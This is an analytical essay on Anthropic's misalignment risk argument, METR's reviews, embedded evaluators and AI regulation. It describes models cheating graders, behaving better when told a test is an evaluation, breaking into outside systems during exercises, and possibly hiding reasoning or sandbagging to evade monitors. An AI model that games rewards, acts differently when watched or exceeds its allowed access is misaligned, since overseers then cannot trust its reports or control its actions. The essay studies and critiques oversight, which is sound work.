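Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, whereas people usually call a whole model aligned or misaligned. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), and if it influences the model's output or plausibly could. Mowshowitz quotes the definition with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long and mostly critical commentary.

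Suppose the hospital's assistant asks a family doctor for a blood result. It may need the result to judge how urgent the case is, or its training may have taught it that such requests keep patients off the waiting list for another week. The two requests could be identical, but only the second would come from a misaligned computation. Anthropic acknowledges in its definition that the tools needed to tell them apart may not exist yet. So nobody can reliably observe misalignment in this sense, though people can observe signs of it, such as a harmful action, a written intention or a suspicious pattern in the model's internal activity.

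The definition is still useful because it does not equate alignment with passing tests. If Anthropic had defined misalignment as whatever its audits flag, a clean audit would prove alignment. But no test can directly refute the claim that a model performs no dangerous misaligned computations, so the argument also needs the premise that dangerous misalignment would leave visible signs.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show how hard the definition is to apply. The models' instructions said that the network was simulated, so whether the computations behind the break-ins were misaligned depends partly on whether the models had worked out that the targets were real. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim.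 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Three factors for each type of misalignment

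Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so it ought to appear in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The two unknown types count only if they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each type,

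risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm not mitigated

The covered risk is the sum of the three products. Mowshowitz calls this formula an accounting identity. It is true whatever the models are like, so it provides no evidence of safety, but it does show which estimates the argument needs. Anthropic gives its estimates in words, so the numbers below are invented.

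| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not mitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 0.7 |

In this example, pervasive misalignment is 100 times less likely than known misalignment but contributes most of the risk, so the total risk depends mainly on the probability of a kind of misalignment nobody has seen.

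Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. If the harm in the last row were 100 instead of 5, that row would contribute 2 and the total would rise from 0.7 to 2.6.

### The eight claims and their support

Anthropic defends its estimates with eight claims. Most of them mix several kinds of support, and the table gives the main ones.

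| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Measurement of how well models can conceal their reasoning and actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Measurement of past misbehaviour, and judgement about how serious it could become |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments, judgement about training, and the alignment assessment |
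| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly experience, with some judgement |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Measurement of safeguards, and judgement about what a model would have to do |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
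| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about people's abilities and motives |

None of the eight limits how much harm pervasive misalignment would do. For that type, the argument relies on a very low probability and some mitigation.

Claim 3 is also stronger than any of the four sub-claims that support it. Anthropic concludes that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and on the alignment assessment. It concludes that such misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and on the particular training these models received. It then combines the four sub-claims to conclude that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This inference can be valid if the sub-claims are independent. Suppose someone starts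 at 20% and each sub-claim halves the odds. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 1.5%. If all four repeat the same information, the odds halve only once and the probability falls to about 11%.

One experiment in the document shows what Claim 4 has to rule out. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, and it learned to cheat for high scores, even on kinds of tasks it had not seen in training. It cheated much less on one coding test when they described the test as an evaluation of cheating. Mowshowitz reports that the model still looked fairly aligned on tasks with no reward or grader. An auditor who used only such tasks could have passed the model despite its cheating on others.

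### What follows if Claim 1 is false

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight its developers rely on. It acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. In safety-case terms, evidence of such capabilities would be a defeater for most of the argument.

Claims 2 to 6 depend on Claim 1 to some extent. Anthropic regards known misbehaviour as limited partly because it has seen no sign of a hidden motive, and unknown misalignment as unlikely partly because it has seen no sign of it. Both inferences are weak if a model can conceal the signs. Claims 7 and 8 depend on Claim 1 less directly, because they concern the list of threats and what people might do on purpose.

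Part of the case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so somebody would notice at least one. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one would be 96%. But if being able to hide one attempt meant the model could hide them all, the chance would stay at 10%.

Mowshowitz points out another problem with Claim 6. Pervasive misalignment can remain unknown only if Anthropic has failed to detect it, and a company is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it didn't detect. An estimate of how well safeguards work in general is therefore too optimistic for this case. Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", which partly allows for this.

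In the invented example, suppose that strong covert capabilities would raise the unmitigated fraction of known harm to 0.3. They would also raise the probability of pervasive misalignment to 0.05 and its unmitigated fraction to 0.9, and the probability of context-dependent misalignment to 0.3 and its unmitigated fraction to 0.5. The three risks would become 0.3, 4.5 and 0.75, and the total would rise from 0.7 to 5.55, almost eight times as much. The formula lists the factors separately, but one false premise would increase several of them together.

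More measurements support Claim 1 than most of the other claims. However, as with DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, a model that was good at hiding things could deliberately do badly on the tests. Evidence from inside the model helps because it doesn't depend entirely on the model's co-operation, and Mowshowitz finds it somewhat reassuring. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its assessment is that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

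The claim also needs fresh evidence for every new model, and it will become harder to defend as models do more without visible reasoning.

### How the argument changed after the pilot

In the first version of Anthropic's argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in October 2025 that the models then in use posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine pathways in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including one for damaging leaks that later versions of the argument dropped. It also lists three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks,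 and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

The first of those claims was the easiest to check, because evaluators could give the model long tasks and count its failures. In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6, with eight pathways and four claims. It replaced the claim that the model was unreliable at long tasks with the claim that limits on hidden reasoning and on complex long-term plans made ambitious harm very difficult under its safeguards. By August the headline claim about ability concerned only covert capabilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues had predicted this move away from inability arguments.

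The subject of the argument also changed. The pilot was about misaligned actions, and the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still called the threat "sabotage", but the August edition is about misaligned computations. This better describes what people worry about, since a model could be dangerous before it has done anything wrong. However, computations are harder to check than a record of actions.

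### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" for most of this period but increasingly qualified it. In April 2026 it called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", and it gave the same rating in the next model's system card in September.

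Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" out of caution because recent cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute had disclosed the incident in its own tests of Mythos 5 ten days before publication, but on 9 September Anthropic was still only planning an alignment assessment of the relevant transcripts.

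It is reasonable to rate a risk higher than the argument for it implies, because the argument may be wrong. In the invented example, the risk is 0.7 if Claim 1 is true and 5.55 if it is false. Someone who gives Claim 1 a 2% chance of being false should expect a risk of about 0.8. If the incidents raise that chance to 10%, the expected risk rises to about 1.2, roughly 50% higher, even though no step of the argument has changed.

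Readers cannot do this calculation for Anthropic's rating because, as Mowshowitz observes, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. If the words had fixed meanings, the overall risk could not have been "very low" when Claim 8 rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

Other documents have used "low" and "very low" almost interchangeably. METR's review of the pilot calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Two months later, a change from "very low" to "low" was supposed to show the public that the company had become more worried.

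If one reader takes a "very low" risk of AI catastrophe to mean one in 10,000 a year and another takes it to mean one in a million, they can both accept the rating while disagreeing by a factor of 100. Anthropic could reduce this ambiguity by giving a wide numerical range, saying whose judgement it reflects, and stating what would move the rating up or down. A single figure such as one in 100,000 could look far more precise than the evidence allows, since nobody has measured the annual probability of an AI catastrophe.

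### What METR accepted and disputed

The fullest outside examination of the alignment evidence is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and they agreed, or mostly agreed, with three of the four claims. They were "uncertain" about the other claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. Most of the August argument depends on a similar claim.

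METR's reviewers mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. They thought the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and they knew of mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, which suggested that it might have missed other things. On METR's programming tasks, for example, they found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though they had not checked the two models in the same way. They also complained that Anthropic never specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without that criterion, Anthropic could describe almost any result short of a disaster as compatible with its claim.

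METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence about the model's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which recorded their opinions and did not measure the model directly. In the final results, none of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question, but METR noted that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

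The review improved the argument. METR had asked for falsifiable claims about the abilities a model would need for sabotage. After Anthropic revised its text in March, METR withdrew two significant objections, including this one, and six minor ones.

METR also said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Evidence from real use avoids some of the problems of artificial tests, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. It is also weak direct evidence about catastrophes, because by the rule of three, four weeks without one rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three every four weeks. It is still useful because a dangerous model might have caused smaller incidents first.

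That inference requires someone to notice the smaller incidents. Anthropic did not discover the January 2026 incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, until August. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test before the model's release. But the reviewers weighed the model's clean record without knowing about an event that would probably have mattered to them.

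The August argument received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review therefore adds a second opinion on the reasoning, formed after the incidents, but no new tests of the models.

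METR had much more access when it reviewed a different threat, that AI might speed up AI research dangerously. Anthropic's early warning threshold for this threat is automation doubling the pace of progress, and the company thought its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

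METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's overall rating while disputing steps in the argument for it. These positions are consistent because a reviewer can have other reasons to believe the conclusion, such as the limits of current models or their record in use. But a developer that cites METR's agreement as support for its argument should also say which steps METR disputed.

### Whether the list of threats is complete

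Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. METR had accepted a similar claim for Opus 4.6, that low risk on all eight pathways indicated low risk of sabotage overall. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 because Anthropic wrote the list and then prepared a defence for each item, so success against the listed threats does not show how Anthropic would cope with an unlisted one. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a system on examples its builders have already seen.

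Mowshowitz also objects that the threat model covers deliberate harm but leaves out honest mistakes and careless work. A model that carelessly sets up a group of faulty agents could do great damage without any misaligned computation of its own. Anthropic can fairly reply that a claim about misalignment need not cover every kind of accident. But then showing that misalignment risk is low is only part of showing that the model is safe, and someone must assess the risk of accidents separately.

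None of the eight pathways on Anthropic's list describes the kind of incident that led the company to raise its rating, in which a model broke into an outside organisation while trying to complete an exercise. The incidents are a small test of the list, and they do not refute Claim 7, which concerns only catastrophic harm, because they caused no catastrophe. Anthropic could test the list further by asking several groups of experts who haven't seen it to write their own, then counting the serious threats they name that its list lacks.

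### Problems found in retrospect

Several of the claims assume that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. Mowshowitz doubts this because Anthropic found its first three incidents only through a search prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz describes the roughly 141,000 transcripts in that search as cases of unintended internet access, whereas Anthropic says only that it believed Claude could have gained access in them. But the search missed the January break-in, which supports Mowshowitz's doubt.

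Anthropic did not notice any of the four break-ins when they happened. All four took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so missing them is closer to one oversight than to four independent ones. They also happened in tests, while much of Claim 5 concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, where its safeguards are different. This weakens the delay as evidence against Claim 5, but the delay still counts against a general assumption that serious misbehaviour will be noticed quickly.

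Anthropic says it used a quick automated search in July, before the much wider one, because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. It has also changed some of its security practices and arranged an independent review by METR.

A similar discovery affected another part of the August document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" before it knew about the gap.

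Mowshowitz credits the company for disclosing problems it could have kept quiet, and agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. But Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments from a company with every reason to present its best ones. After reading them, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident that the risk was low, and would be inclined to rate it "medium".

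## Who checks the evidence and who sets the pass mark

Most readers of Anthropic's argument cannot judge whether the "low" risk rating is right, because much of the evidence is confidential and nobody has agreed how low the risk has to be. The hospital is better placed to judge its assistant because it owns the test letters, is not the supplier, and has its clinical leaders set the pass mark before the test. A company that builds a model and uses it internally makes the safety claim, holds the evidence and decides whether the result is good enough.

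### Repeating, inspecting and judging

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same model version, prompts, settings and grader. If the model works as an agent, the outsider also needs the same harness and computing budget. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the session and kept the relevant details. An outsider who left out that feature would record a lower score and might underestimate how dangerous the model is.

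Repeating a test can expose a lucky run or a miscounted score, but any fault in the test's design will recur. If the supplier of the referral assistant dropped the 2,000 letters that crashed the software, rerunning the other 10,000 would give the same clean result. The hospital has to inspect the underlying data to discover the missing letters, including the records of abandoned runs and the grader's individual decisions.

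For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. The documents already existed, so they were not written to satisfy METR, but Anthropic chose which ones to share. The answers and interviews depended more on staff candour. Checking alignment claims may also require access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, because a deceptive model that recognises a test can look harmless.

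Judging whether an argument holds requires expertise and a full statement of the argument, but not always secret data. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulation require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the list of threats is complete and that the proxy tasks are valid. An argument can fail because of unjustified assumptions even if every test in it is repeatable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

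In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited any work in which outsiders had replicated, audited or red-teamed its main result. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such work runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common.

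That is probably right, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is still in progress. The interval is also valid only if the ten papers are a random sample. Outsiders can seldom replicate a result before it is published, so a new paper may have no check to cite. Researchers would have to follow a set of papers for several years and count the later replications to learn how often others verify alignment research.

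### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which testing the model alone cannot cover. In September 2026, after their companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

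Six METR staff have since started work at Anthropic, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the relevant evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are therefore supposed to examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

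Anthropic used that power in November, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Someone other than the claimant has therefore checked the evidence, but much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's.

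OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

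Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two assessments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms of Apollo's agreement. The table compares these two arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
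|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
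| Further limits on publication | No company veto | No use of staff statements unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether important findings rest on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

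The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table for a public reader. Developers' strongest models are often internal, and OpenAI could keep results about a troubling model from the public by leaving it unreleased. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see them.

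Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could reasonably deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

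### Checking stated claims

Apollo Research's assessment is unusual because it starts with four claims that its evidence could count against: training did not give the model an incentive to undermine oversight, strong tests and red teaming do not elicit such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo wants third parties to carry out such assessments as a standard part of AI safety, either by examining a training run themselves or by verifying the developer's claims about it. The evaluators would need the final model, intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs.

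One transcript of an attempt would refute the third claim, that models have not tried to undermine oversight in internal use. But the value of a search that finds none depends on the fourth claim, that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Suppose monitors catch 30% of attempts and a model makes three. If detections are independent, the monitors will miss all three about 34% of the time (0.7³). Apollo should therefore measure the detection rate first, perhaps by planting attempts in the records, and report it alongside any search that finds no attempts.

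The four claims are also not yet testable, because they include no number of hours for "strong" red teaming and no rate for "detectable". If Apollo and OpenAI set these numbers after seeing the results, they will have as much room for interpretation as a developer assessing itself.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is socially close to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably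 have to withdraw from an audit.

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that because it needed good relations with the companies, it challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this candid, but readers cannot examine the claims it left out.

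An endorsement, like a clean audit, is good evidence only if an unsafe system would probably not have received one. If a reviewer endorses 95% of safe systems but, under pressure, also endorses 60% of unsafe ones, an endorsement lowers the odds that a system is unsafe by only about a third. METR has been willing to dispute Anthropic's arguments, which is evidence that it does not endorse Anthropic's conclusions automatically. But it has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time, so its record does not show whether it would, or could, publish a finding that a commercially important model was too dangerous to use.

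Gyges's point about authority is the strongest of these objections, because more disclosure would not answer it. Evaluators who can publish but cannot stop a release rely on embarrassment, customers or a regulator to make a company act, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law. Still, an evaluator whose access can be revoked can find problems that one with no access would miss, and a company that expels an evaluator after a critical report gives the public a warning.

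### Grading the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions.

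- Level 1 represents the best practice at the time of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

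By this standard, an evaluator who can see only the records a company selects has not ruled out deception, even if the staff are friendly and open. The scale would also make it harder for a company to present a six-week review of some alignment tests as an audit of its safety.

Brundage and colleagues also address the conflicts that Gyges describes. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation. Each audit would state the conditions under which its findings hold and would lapse when those conditions changed. Under this rule, the hospital's certificate for version 3.2 of the assistant would lapse when the supplier installed version 3.3.

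Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work from such a system. That is a reason to have someone else set the accreditation rules, but not to reject the levels. The more important limit is that the levels grade the audit, not the AI system. A Level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, but somebody would still have to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

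### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved.

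California's law does not set the thresholds or require an outside evaluation. A developer must follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but it has little to enforce if the developer's framework is vague.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter goes further than SB 53. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, explain how they will decide whether each risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and describes foreseeable conditions in which it would no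 longer hold, much as a safety case should identify its defeaters.

The code also normally requires independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. It requires each provider to set a pass mark but lets the provider choose the level, so two companies that sign the code could measure the same ability and set different pass marks. The AI Office can question a weak justification, but without a common threshold it has to argue each case separately.

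### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. "Adequate" is an open-ended requirement, like "appropriate" in the EU AI Act, and the proposal does not address what evidence would be enough to meet it.

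OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute early in training, before they know what the model can do. But to compare models, they would have to agree on the text, which no model should have seen in training, and on the unit of text over which perplexity is calculated. Suppose two models each give a short passage a total probability of one in 256. If one divides the passage into four tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are 4 and 2, although they predict the passage equally well.

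Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, because models also learn to exploit their graders from rewards.

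According to Kaplan's reply, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that count includes all the computing that SB 53 covers, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. A perplexity limit could become outdated in the same way, so any agreement would need a procedure for replacing its measure.

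### Fixed bars or better evidence first

The case for a fixed bar is that a company under commercial pressure should not decide whether its own results are good enough, especially after seeing them. A common bar would also assure each developer that its rivals could not gain an advantage by accepting more risk. If governments wait until the science is settled, companies will deploy several more generations of models first.

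In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on third-party investigations at METR, argues that the discussion of verification is premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, Cotra writes, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. If a regulator made that score a legal pass mark, companies would have an even stronger reason to train for it. The UK's AI Security Institute has also described the science as too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

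Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce and publish far more concrete evidence. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could help write the standards, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. But the most informative evidence may also be the most valuable to competitors, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. Companies probably won't publish that evidence voluntarily, so a regulator may have to require them to share it at least with several competing groups of evaluators.

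Cotra also eventually wants shared standards, enforced across the industry and between countries, so the disagreement is mainly about timing. Regulators could set some pass marks now for the evidence instead of the model. For example, they could refuse to count a clean alignment audit unless the same auditors, using the same methods, had found at least 80% of the problems planted in comparable models. The 80% would be somewhat arbitrary, and planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. But a regulator could enforce the rule without first deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and could raise the figure as methods improve.

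Regulators could also require each developer to publish, before testing, the result that would stop it from using or releasing the model. The developer might choose a lenient figure, but outsiders could criticise it in advance and hold the developer to it afterwards. How much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable depends on what people stand to gain and lose, so better measurement will not settle it. The hospital's patients can challenge its choice of 95%, and people who might die in an AI catastrophe have at least as strong a claim to a say in the limit. That is a reason for legislatures to set it, rather than the companies or their evaluators.
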